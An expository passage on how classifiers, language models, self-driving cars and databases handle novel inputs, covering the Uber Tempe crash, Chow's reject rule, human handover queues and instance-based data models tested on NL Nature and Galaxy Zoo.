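This circuit looks a lot like Dietterich and Guyer's account of image classifiers, in which a detector responds to the absence of familiar features. Claude's "unknown name" features fit this account even though they are active for unfamiliar names, because they seem to switch on for any name and switch off when the model recognises it. The deciding signal is again whether the input is familiar. The typical mistake is also similar, since recognising Karpathy's name keeps the model from detecting that it lacks a fact about him, just as recognising a car keeps a classifier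 from detecting the hoverboard beside it.

Claude differs usefully from an ordinary classifier, which needs an added threshold to reject any input. Fine-tuning has made Claude decline to answer by default unless the subject is familiar.

An unfamiliar name is only partly comparable to an input that fits no category. The model already has every category it needs for Michael Batkin, who is a person and might be an athlete, and it has a list of sports, but it lacks a fact about him. With an undescribed species of beetle, a model could get every visible fact right, such as the colour, size and number of legs, and still have no class to put it in. Ferrando and colleagues and the Anthropic researchers used named entities, so their results do not show whether similar features mark a kind of thing that has no name.

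The same distinction applies to benchmarks that count how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. A model that rarely invents birth dates may still force a new kind of complaint into an old category. The experiments with missing options are closer to the category problem, but in most of them the model knew the right answer, which was just missing from the list. This is the easiest case for a system, because asking the model an open question may recover the missing name.

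### Describing a thing that has no name

A vision-language model can also describe an object whose name it has never learned. If shown a hoverboard, for example, it can describe a low board with a wheel at each end and a person standing on it. The model still chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, but tokens combine into practically unlimited descriptions, which can keep details that any single label would lose.

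Most of the evidence on the quality of such descriptions is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. The vision-language models that hardly ever chose "none of the above" for birds and dogs were judging options without class names. A model that can't tell when none of the options fits a picture may also describe an unfamiliar bird too imprecisely to distinguish it from similar species. However, those models were small, and choosing among given options is a different task from writing a description.

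Language models can also be inconsistent when they name categories themselves. In *LabelMate* (2026), models labeled software problem reports without a preset list and produced large, fragmented sets of labels, which would make it hard to filter the reports or reuse a label. Even when each label is accurate, two reports of the same new kind of problem can get different labels.

*TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers a user's own things, such as a blue cup or a particular dog. When an object comes up in conversation, the system retrieves the most similar objects from its memory, giving extra weight to recent details. The model then decides whether the object is one of these or a new one. A new object gets its own identifier and list of attributes. Sometimes the same object ends up with two identifiers, so the system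 periodically compares its entries and looks for pairs to merge.

This design shows how descriptions can stand in for a name. But a cup and a dog belong to familiar kinds, so recognising them again is easier than describing something of an unfamiliar kind. A designer who wants to rely on descriptions should test them on unfamiliar objects, for example by giving people a model's description of one and asking them to pick out the object from pictures of its closest look-alikes.

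## Deciding what the system does after "unknown"

Rejecting an input only marks the system's usual label as unreliable. Another component then has to brake, ask a person or carry on, and a good detector is little use if that component responds badly. In the best-documented example, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

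The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and in a more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened.

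### The crash in Tempe

The software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue along its lane.

Two rules turned out to be dangerous. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The NTSB reconstructed what followed:

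| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
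| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Like "other", the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" were harmful, because they led the software to predict that she would travel along the next lane. She was not strictly a novel input, since "pedestrian" was on the list of labels, but these rules would have mishandled a novel object in the same way. Even labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from movement it had observed while the label stayed the same.

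The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator in the driver's seat. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit her at about 39 mph.

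The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the pause began. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the limits also restricted how quickly braking could build up. The seconds lost while the labels kept changing therefore mattered more than the pause.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a video. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures to keep them alert; the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The labelling rules are therefore only part of the explanation,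 although the NTSB did find that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the pause and let the car brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe. It also reactivated Volvo's systems, put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The simulation does not show how much each change helped, because the new software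 also labelled her correctly.

### Keeping the measurements

An object's position and speed come from the sensors and do not depend on its label. Suppose a car detects an object 6 metres to the side of its lane and, a second later, 4.8 metres to the side. The object is approaching at 1.2 metres per second and will reach the lane in four seconds. If the software changes the label and discards the first position, it cannot calculate the object's speed and may predict that the object will never enter the lane.

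Keeping the history takes few resources, but the software must still check that it is following the same object. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the van's earlier positions don't help predict where the pedestrian will go. Position and movement are better evidence than the label, which may change only because the classifier is unsure. Repeated label changes can also be a warning that the object fits none of the classes well.

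### A cautious default and its price

Every residual category has some behaviour attached to it, even if nobody chose it. Uber's system treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were in the car's way. A more cautious default would be to treat an unidentified object as able to move in any direction. If an object 5 metres from the lane could move at 2 metres per second, the car would have to allow for it reaching the lane in 2.5 seconds. Applying this rule to every bin and bush beside the road would slow the car to a crawl, so a designer might relax it for objects that have stayed still for several seconds.

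*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to flag unknown objects without flagging everything else. The team recorded real streets by day and night, in rain and snow. On or beside the road were objects outside the 19 known classes, such as ladders, office chairs and shopping trolleys. Models had to label every lidar point (a spot where the car's laser scanner detected a surface) as one of the known classes or as an "outlier".

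The best method had an AUROC of 0.917, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 32.7% of the points on known ones. The researchers then fixed a threshold using separate scenes, as a designer would have to. With that threshold, only about 1% of the points that were either flagged or on an unknown object were both. Nearly all the flagged points belonged to ordinary things such as roads and walls, because unknown objects are so rare. The average score for labelling the known classes, calculated in the same way, also fell from 41% to 23% once the system could reject points.

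A car that braked for every flagged point would hardly move. The figures overstate how often a car would brake needlessly, because the test did not group neighbouring points and follow them over time, as a real system would. They still explain why Uber worried about false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

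Too little caution also causes crashes with things that don't move. In 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars that could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. The cars had been in 16 such collisions, which injured no one. In an explanation quoted by Fox Business in *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*, Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. The response can fail even when the detector is perfect.

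### Broader classes and sets of labels

A system that can't choose between specific classes may still be able to choose a broader one. Suppose a classifier gives an object 45% for pedestrian, 40% for bicyclist and 15% for vehicle. No single label is convincing, but the first two add up to 85% for "person on foot or on a bicycle". That is enough for the car to leave plenty of room and prepare for the person to cross. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) takes a broadly similar approach to objects outside a car's fixed classes, by considering which information about an object the car needs.

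Answering with a broader class should work best when the new input is similar to a known category. If a network mistakes a new species for a known one of the same genus, a system that answered with the genus would be right.

The system can also return every label whose probability exceeds a threshold and let the next component choose an action acceptable for all of them. The labels don't have to form a natural group. For example, if an object on the road is 90% likely to be a plastic bag and 10% likely to be a dog, a car that acts on the most probable label will drive on. But if the penalty is 1 for braking, 50 for hitting a dog and 0 for hitting a bag, driving on has an expected penalty of 5, so the car should brake.

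Both methods rely on the probabilities of the known classes. If the model gives a novel object a 98% probability for a single wrong class, nothing prompts the system to use a broader label, and the set contains only that class.

### Representing occupied space

A car can avoid an obstacle without identifying what it is. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the self-driving company Waabi. For any point in space, now or a few moments ahead, the model predicts whether something occupies it, whether that thing would block the car or is a surface the car can drive on, and how the thing is moving.

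The training labels come from the sensors instead of human annotators. If a laser pulse bounces back from 30 metres away, the space between the sensor and that point must be empty, and the researchers count a short stretch just beyond it as occupied. They separate obstacles from road by measuring height above the ground and estimating depth and surface slope from camera images. Radar shows how fast things are approaching or receding.

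They tested this on *Spotting the Unexpected*, a dataset of rarely seen objects on roads. Their automatic labels covered 79.9% of the obstacles (recall), compared with 59.5% for the best labels from open-vocabulary models, even though they had added the names of the unusual objects to the prompt. The gap was much smaller after they trained the complete model on each kind of label. Recall was then 71.3% with their labels and 68.8% with the open-vocabulary ones, so even the better version missed more than a quarter of the obstacles.

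A car sometimes needs to know what is occupying a space as well as which space is occupied. A child and a cardboard box can block the same space, but only the child may suddenly run. A map of occupied space also doesn't show that a plastic bag is harmless. But a system that must identify unfamiliar objects as well as map occupied space faces the detection problem again. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does both, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.655 for unfamiliar objects.

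One solution is to use classes where they fit and geometry for the rest. Aurora (2021), which develops driverless lorries, requires its software to account for everything the sensors detect, a principle it calls "no measurement left behind". Aurora's *Seeing with Superhuman Clarity* describes one layer that tracks recognised road users and a second, the "Remainder Explainer", that handles objects that don't fit a category such as car or pedestrian. Both sources are the company's own accounts, not independent tests.

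### Chow's rule

When a system can either give a label or reject the input, the classic method is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it with an error costing 1 and a rejection costing $c$, where $c$ is below 0.5. If the top class has probability $p$, giving that label has an expected cost of $1 - p$. Rejection is cheaper when

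$$p < 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.2$, the system rejects any input whose top probability is below 80%, the same threshold that Kang and colleagues built into their rewards. It accepts an input with a top probability of 97.6%, because the expected loss from labelling it seems to be only 0.024.

The calculation is correct only if one of the known classes is the right one, because the 97.6% really means "97.6% cat, assuming that this is a cat, a truck or an aeroplane". If $q$ is the probability that the input belongs to any known class, the label is right with probability $qp$, and the system should reject the input when

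$$qp < 1 - c$$

If there is an even chance that the input is novel, the label is right with probability $0.5 \times 0.976$, or 48.8%. Accepting the label has an expected loss of 0.512, more than twice the loss from rejecting the input. With $c = 0.2$, the system should reject this input whenever the chance of novelty exceeds about 18%.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove a more general version, which rejects an input $x$ when

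$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})(1 - p) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting a known input and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting a novel one. The first term accounts for doubt about which known class is right. The second compares how common such an input is among novel inputs and among known ones. Chow's rule omits this second term. In one of the paper's examples, all the known classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the top probability is then 10% whether the chance of a new class is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on it can separate the two cases.

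Nobody knows $P_{\text{out}}$ in advance. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest combining the top probability with a separate novelty score, or learning the ratio from a sample of real inputs that mixes known and novel ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the known-class probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule is no longer optimal even for known classes, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

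A designer also has to decide what $c$ includes. Setting aside a photograph for a biologist may add a minute of work, while stopping a car on a motorway could cause a collision. The value of $c$ can also change from hour to hour if rejected inputs have to wait for a person.

### Handing over to a person

A handover works only if the person is paying attention and has enough time to act. In the Tempe crash, the system alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect its failures less often when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make the person monitoring it less reliable as a safeguard.

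Waymo's cars can instead ask the company's remote human "fleet response" agents questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked an agent to confirm first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion.

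If 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, together they can answer 40 a minute. They can reply promptly when 10 requests arrive each minute, but when 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take 15 minutes to reach a person. Novel inputs can cause similar surges, because every car in the fleet may fail to recognize a new kind of road sign or scooter in the same week.

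The designer has to choose what the system does while it waits. Stopping is safe for one car on a quiet street, but Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so people may have to free particular cars first. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. The system could also group similar requests, so that ten cars waiting at the same junction share one answer.

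## Recording a thing before it has a class

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software ignored the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label, as if they belonged to the label. Many databases similarly tie facts to classes. Since the 1970s, critics have argued that a system should record a thing first and classify it later, if at all.

Kent (1978), in *Data and Reality*, compared data structures to maps. Real highways aren't red, and nobody can see contour lines on a mountain. A database schema likewise contains divisions that are useful to its designers but may not exist in the world. Kent doubted that any formal system could capture information completely, but he thought people should judge data models as tools, by their usefulness. Avancier's *Data and Reality*, a training company's page about the book, quotes his remark that a thing's category may depend on its position, surroundings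 or use. For example, a crate can be packaging in a warehouse and a seat at a picnic.

### Records with the same fields

A traditional database record is a fixed row of fields. Kent (1979) showed in *Limitations of Record Based Information Models* that this design rests on two assumptions that often fail.

A database table works well when all things of the same type have the same kinds of facts, as employees all have a name, a department and a salary. It works badly for clothing, because sleeve length applies to shirts, heel size to shoes and waist size to trousers. A table with a column for each of these would be mostly empty.

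The other assumption is that a field holds the same kind of value in every record. Suppose a company assigns cars either to employees, who have six-digit numbers, or to departments, which have four-character codes. The designer can provide a field for each and leave one empty, or create two types of record. Either way, the design has to change when the company starts assigning cars to branch offices. If there are $m$ kinds of equipment and $n$ kinds of assignee, the designer needs either a single record type with $m + n + 2$ fields, only four of which are filled in for any record, or $m \times n$ separate record types. With six kinds of equipment and five kinds of assignee, that means 13 fields or 30 record types.

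For varied things, Kent suggested redefining a record as a chain of field names and values, so that each thing has only the fields that apply to it. He did not claim that alternatives to conventional records were more efficient for processing large amounts of uniform data.

### The assumption of inherent classification

In 2000, Jeffrey Parsons and Yair Wand named a more basic problem, the assumption of inherent classification. This is the assumption that a thing can be stored only as a member of a predefined class. Su (2003), in *A Database Management System to Support the Instance-based Data Model*, built two databases on their ideas and lists the difficulties they traced to this assumption:

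- When an organisation redefines a class, somebody may have to restructure its records. Deleting the class can delete information about its members.
- A thing may belong to two classes when neither is a kind of the other, such as a hospital's employees and its patients.
- An exceptional thing may not fit the definition of any class.
- Two databases with different classes are hard to merge or to connect.

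*On the Relevance of Classification Theory to Database Design* (Parsons, 1994) gives an example of a company whose departments define "customer" differently. The accounting department wants a customer's billing address, credit rating and purchases. The marketing department wants occupation, income and sales potential, and it also counts people who have not bought anything yet as customers. A designer can create two subclasses, or one large class with many empty fields. If the shipping department adds a third definition, the designer may have to change the schema again.

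Parsons and Wand started from the principles that the world consists of things that have properties, and that classes are abstractions people create to describe useful similarities among things. It follows that recognising a thing should come before classifying it, and that no single set of classes is the correct one. Parsons had already proved formally that, under his rules for a good set of classes, any domain with more than one property allows more than one such set.

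Their two-layer model puts these principles into practice. The instance layer stores things and their properties. An intrinsic property, such as length, belongs to one thing, while a mutual property, such as "found on", links two or more. The class layer stores only definitions, each of which is a set of properties. If $P(x)$ is the set of properties recorded for a thing $x$, and $D_C$ is the definition of class $C$, then

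$$x \in C \iff D_C \subseteq P(x)$$

A thing belongs to every class whose defining properties it has, so it may belong to several classes or to none. Changing a class's definition changes which things belong to it without changing any stored fact.

### One insect stored both ways

Suppose a walker finds a tiny wingless insect on a birch tree and cannot identify it. A class-first database requires a species and has other fields only for the date, place and number seen. If she guesses, the record will probably be false. If she chooses "unknown", the record will be true, but it will omit the most useful thing she noticed, the missing wings, because there is no field for them.

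An instance-based record might look like this:

| Instance | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4071 | Legs | 6 |
| 4071 | Waist | Narrow |
| 4071 | Wings | None |
| 4071 | Length | 4 mm |
| 4071 | Found on | Instance 212 |

Instance 212 is the birch. If the class layer defines an insect as a thing with six legs, the new record already counts as an insect. (For simplicity, the example treats "no wings" as a property, although in Parsons and Wand's philosophy lacking something is not a property.)

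A year later, a biologist defines a new class, "wingless wasp", as an insect with a narrow waist and no wings. Instance 4071 joins the class without anybody editing it, but so does every worker ant in the database. Ants have bent antennae, so the biologist adds straight antennae to the definition. This removes the ants, but it also removes instance 4071, because the walker did not mention its antennae.

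The design's main advantage is that neither change of definition destroyed any data. But a definition cannot use a property that nobody recorded, though a photograph might have supplied the missing information.

### Facts that nobody recorded

A database also needs a rule for missing facts. Many databases make the closed-world assumption, under which a missing fact counts as false. A search for insects without wings would then return every insect whose record has no information about wings. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so the search returns only insects recorded as wingless.

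Description logics, which are formal languages for defining classes by their properties, make the open-world assumption. *CLASSIC* (Borgida, Brachman and colleagues) describes an early system of this kind. A user can create an individual called Rocky and record only that he is a "thing", the most general class. The user may later add that Rocky is a student, drives at least two things and drives only sports cars. The system then classifies him as a "rich kid", a class that another user has defined by exactly these conditions. A user can also "close" a list, for instance by stating that Rocky drives nothing except the cars already recorded.

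The open-world assumption concerns unknown facts. It is different from open-world recognition, in which a model learns new classes. CLASSIC cannot detect that a class is missing, but it can store a thing without a specific class for as long as necessary.

Recognition by definition works only for classes that somebody can define. In CLASSIC, "car" is a primitive concept with no complete definition, so a user has to state that something is a car. Most everyday categories are like this. Parsons acknowledged that many concepts have vague boundaries, but started with well-defined classes because organisations often use them. People train neural networks to recognise cats largely because nobody can list the properties that all cats and only cats have.

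### The NL Nature field experiment

NL Nature, a website where people report wild plants and animals in Newfoundland and Labrador, at first asked users to choose a species from a list. *An Information Modeling Approach to Improve Quality of User-Generated Content* (Lukyanenko, 2014) shows a record from the original version in which a user classified a bird as a merlin, a small falcon, and admitted to guessing.

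*Expecting the Unexpected* (Lukyanenko, Parsons and colleagues, 2019) reports a six-month experiment that randomly assigned new users of the site to one of two forms. The class-based form offered 343 species, and users who were unsure could tick a box marked "unknown or uncertain species" and write a comment. The instance-based form accepted any class or attribute, so a user could enter "bird" or "has one antler".

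| | Class-based form | Instance-based form |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 42 | 39 |
| Observations | 87 | 390 |
| Reports of species missing from the list | 7 | 119 |
| Share of observations that named a species | 94% | 54% |

The first count leaves out six observations that did not name a species, but including them would raise it only to 93.

A more serious problem is that a few enthusiasts produced most of the data. Four users supplied 81% of the instance-based observations, and one of them made 236 of the 390. Without the four most active users in each group, the averages are 2.1 observations per user for the instance-based form and 1.4 for the class-based form. Lukyanenko and colleagues used a statistical test suited to uneven data and still found a difference. If the forms had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The size of the gap is much less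 certain, because nobody knows how many observations the most active user would have made with the other form.

The same caution applies to the 119 reports of unlisted species. The published average and standard deviation imply that one user made at least about half of them.

The failed entries are better evidence of how a fixed list affects people. One user of the class-based form typed "otter", which was not on the list because it does not name a single species. When the system rejected it, the user recorded "Little Brown Bat" under the same observation number. Another tried to enter "black bear scat", failed twice and settled for "Black Bear", so the database recorded a bear instead of droppings. These are just a few cases, but a researcher who saw only the finished records would have had no reason to doubt them.

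Most of the 119 reports of unlisted species probably concerned species that biologists know well. But one report on the instance-based form led entomologists to collect specimens of an Asian mosquito that nobody had recorded in that part of North America. Another described a wingless wasp that matched no known species, though the researchers could not confirm from the report that it was new.

People who fill in a fixed form can still make discoveries if they can report oddities elsewhere. Volunteers who classify galaxies for Galaxy Zoo, for example, can report them on its discussion forum. NL Nature also had a forum, which both groups could use.

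### Accurate but vague answers

The field experiment could not measure accuracy because the researchers didn't know what the users had seen. So they showed pictures to 108 business students, who had taken few or no university biology courses. Each student saw six plants and animals, for 40 seconds apiece, and reported them on one of the two forms. Some students saw familiar species such as the American robin, while others saw less familiar ones such as the red-breasted nuthatch, or unfamiliar ones such as the Lapland longspur.

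| Pictures | Form | Pictures that got an answer | Correct answers | Answers that named a species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Class-based | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Familiar | Instance-based | 100% | 97% | 33% |
| Less familiar | Class-based | 69% | 12% | 100% |
| Less familiar | Instance-based | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar | Class-based | 40% | 2% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Instance-based | 100% | 96% | 4% |

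The students' answers were far more accurate on the instance-based form, but the researchers counted "bird" as a correct answer for a robin. The form let students give a true but vague answer instead of a wrong species or no answer, but it did not help anybody recognise a Lapland longspur. "Duck" is of little use to a biologist counting ring-necked ducks, though it does less damage than a false "mallard".

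The students' descriptions were also accurate. Two of the researchers checked 824 attributes against the pictures and found that 95% were right for familiar species and 98% for the other two groups. People can therefore describe a thing quite reliably without knowing what it is, at least when it is a plant or animal in a clear picture.

### Recovering the species afterwards

Vague records are more useful if somebody can work out the species later. Lukyanenko and colleagues tested this with 125 non-experts' descriptions of 16 species. Local naturalists identified 41% of the species on average when they saw only the descriptions, one attribute at a time, and 59% when they saw photographs. When they could not settle on one species, they could usually narrow the choice to fewer than five.

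The researchers also trained several standard machine-learning programs on the descriptions. The best one combined many small decision trees and had an average F-measure of 0.76 out of 1. For each species, this measure combines how often the program is right when it names that species with the share of that species' records it finds.

The program was a closed-set classifier, because it could choose only from a list of the 16 species. It can make records of known species more precise, but it can't help with unexpected finds, which are the best reason to use an instance-based form. The naturalists had no such list, which is one reason Lukyanenko and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly.

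They recommend instance-based collection for projects with a broad subject, untrained contributors and unforeseeable uses. They recommend class-based collection for a narrow project with trained contributors and a settled purpose, such as counting puffins in one area.

### The defence of classes

*Representing instances* (Lukyanenko, Parsons and Samuel, 2019) extended the argument to conceptual modelling, in which designers diagram and describe a system before they build it, and called for modelling languages that give instances the primary role. *The case for classes and instances* (Eriksson, Johannesson and Bergholtz, 2019) agreed that instances deserve more attention but rejected the conclusion that designers can model them without classes.

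They objected to the assumptions that instances are mainly material things and that a class needs a comprehensive and stable list of attributes. In their view, an instance is anything that people can uniquely refer to and identify when they communicate, and they need a class to do this.

An invoice, for example, exists because a company issued it as one, and its number distinguishes it from the company's other invoices. Nobody finds an object, notes its properties and concludes that it is an invoice. *Speaking things into existence* (2022) develops this idea for institutional objects in general, and argues that a model based on properties differs from one based on this kind of identity.

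The objection partly applies to physical things too. A photograph of an ants' nest could be recorded as one nest or 500 ants, so an observer must decide what counts as one thing before giving it a number. Recorded properties don't always identify a thing either. In Parsons and Wand's theory, no two things have exactly the same properties, but two records easily can, since people write down only a few of them. If two walkers each report a brown otter in the same river, nobody can tell from the database whether they saw one otter or two.

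Part of the answer is that Parsons and Wand did not propose to abolish classes. Dorani (2023), in *Comparing Information Extraction Between Instance-Based Data Models and Relational Data Models*, lists the benefits they saw in classes. Classes simplify the world, help people communicate, reduce storage, and let people infer what they have not observed, such as that an animal classified as a bird probably lays eggs. They also help to create social realities, which covers the point about invoices.

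The remaining disagreement is about whether recording or classifying comes first. A class as broad as "organism" is enough to number an unidentified insect and start its record, so a designer can leave the species for later. An invoice needs its specific class first. The case for recording before classifying is therefore strongest for physical things that people or sensors observe, and weak for things that exist only because an institution has declared them.

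### The cost of working out classes later

A database that does not store which things belong to a class has to work this out for every query about that class. Su measured the effect with two small prototypes of 217 instances each. One kept a list of each instance's properties, and the other stored only a file for each property, listing the instances that had it.

In the second prototype, a request for the first names and identity numbers of everything that had both took 22.9 units of time. A request for last names and numbers, limited to the class "employee", took 252.1 units, or 11 times as long, because the program had to check which instances met the definition. The first prototype took 22.6 and 31.3 units for the same requests.

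Su suggested shortening each class's definition to only the properties that distinguish it from other classes. Everybody has a name, for example, so the definition of an employee does not need to include "name". In one test, this reduced the time needed to retrieve all employees from 51.3 to 12.4 units. A designer can also store a list of each class's members, but the database must then update the lists whenever a property or a definition changes.

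Su did not time queries on the same data in an ordinary relational database, which keeps each class in its own table. The timings therefore show which queries are slow in an instance-based database, but not how much slower they are than in a relational one. The computers and software are also more than 20 years old.

People's time is a cost too. Dorani gave 38 students the same information in one of two forms and asked them questions about it. The class-based version had a separate spreadsheet for each class. The instance-based version had a single sheet with three columns, for an instance, a relationship and a second instance. The table gives the average scores out of five:

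| Task | Class-based | Instance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Find information about one class | 4.93 | 4.33 |
| Combine information from several classes | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Understand how things are related | 2.73 | 3.65 |
| Say how many things a relationship can involve | 3.60 | 2.60 |

The instance-based group also finished sooner, in about 26 minutes compared with 33. But only 14 students in each group gave usable answers to the questions in the first two rows, and the dataset was small enough to read in a spreadsheet. The result may also depend on the layout, since one group could search a single sheet while the other had to combine several. Dorani notes that an earlier experiment by Saghafi and colleagues, which favoured instance-based data, used only retrieval questions that combined information from several classes. The instance-based group did better on that kind of question here as well.

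A system can use both designs by keeping the instance-based record as the original and building ordinary tables from it for the classes people query every day. If somebody redefines a class, the system rebuilds the table.

### Feature vectors compared with instance-based records

The database literature described here does not discuss neural networks, so the following comparison is an analysis, not a finding from either field.

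A classifier seems at first to separate descriptions from definitions in the same way. The feature vector $z$ describes an input without naming its class, and each class has its own list of weights, which works somewhat like a definition. An engineer who has stored the vectors of old inputs can add a class by fitting new weights to a few of them, just as the biologist added "wingless wasp" without changing the old records.

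The resemblance breaks down because training with labels shaped the features themselves, even though the network computes the class after the features. The walker noted that her insect had no wings although no class in the database depended on it. A network trained only on cats, trucks and aeroplanes may discard information that doesn't help tell those three classes apart, and adding a class later cannot recover it. Storing only feature vectors is therefore like letting the walker fill in only the fields required by the current list of species.

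People's descriptions are selective too, so the difference is one of degree. The walker left out the antennae because she didn't know they mattered. A network with broad pretraining, such as DINOv3, keeps far more than one trained on three labels, so its vectors are closer to a true instance layer, though they still contain only what its training led it to keep.

Old feature vectors also become hard to use after a network is retrained, because the 40th number in a vector, unlike a phrase such as "narrow waist", has a meaning only within one version of one network. An engineer can't safely compare new vectors with old ones without recomputing the old ones from the original inputs.

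### What to store with each input

The raw input is the most important thing to keep. For a photograph, this means the whole picture, not just an object detector's crop, because a detector trained on known classes may have cut off the unfamiliar part. The naturalists did better with photographs than with descriptions, which supports keeping the raw input. A later network can also extract features from it that today's network ignores. The time, place and device belong in the record too, since nobody can recover them from the picture.

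A free description adds details that the picture may not show, such as a smell, a sound or what the animal did next. NL Nature's users volunteered such details, including that an animal was mating or wore a tag. The person should write the description before seeing the system's label, because the label might influence it. A vision-language model can also write the description, but it should be marked as model-written, because the model may have described a familiar object that isn't there.

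The record also needs an identifier that does not depend on the class. The label should be an entry in the record, with its score, its date and the version of the model that assigned it. When a new model assigns a different label, the system should add it and keep the old one. An input whose label changes with every model version may fit none of the classes.

Feature vectors are still worth storing, because they make it quick to search for similar inputs. They also take up much less space than the original inputs. A vector of 768 numbers needs about 3 kilobytes, while a photograph may need 3 megabytes. At a million inputs a day, the vectors would fill 3 gigabytes and the photographs 3 terabytes. Photographs of people also raise privacy problems, and the law may require an organisation to delete them after a time.

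An organisation that can't keep every raw input can store all the rejected ones and a random sample of the rest. Storing only the rejected inputs would lose every novel input that the classifier confidently accepted. The system in the earlier threshold example rejected 575 of 10,000 inputs and wrongly accepted 20 novel ones. Storing all the rejected inputs and a random 1% of the rest means keeping about 670 photographs. On average, the random sample will include one wrongly accepted novel input for every 50,000 inputs the system receives. Even at that low rate, a new kind of thing that keeps appearing will eventually turn up in the sample, even if the detector never rejects it.

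## Finding a missing category and adding it

An organisation that keeps its rejected inputs and a sample of the accepted ones can look for missing categories, which are recurring kinds of input that its system has no class for. Someone still has to notice each recurring kind, decide whether it deserves a class, and add the class without making the system worse at recognising the existing ones.

### The green peas

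The Galaxy Zoo website asked volunteers to sort pictures of galaxies by shape. Lukyanenko, Parsons and Wiersma (2016) report in *Emerging problems of data quality in citizen science* that the form offered three shapes, and that the organisers added a forum because people were sending so many comments and questions.

Some volunteers noticed small, round, bright green objects and asked about them on the forum. *When Scientists Become Social Scientists* (2018) describes how twelve of them formed a "Peas Corps" and opened a thread to collect examples. *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas* (Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues, 2009) reports that the thread soon held more than a hundred. Most of the objects turned out to be compact galaxies that were forming stars very fast for their size.

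The sky survey that supplied the pictures had its own classification software, which had labelled most of the peas as stars because they looked like single points. Checking the volunteers' accuracy would not have revealed the missing category either, since that check covers only the shapes listed on the form.

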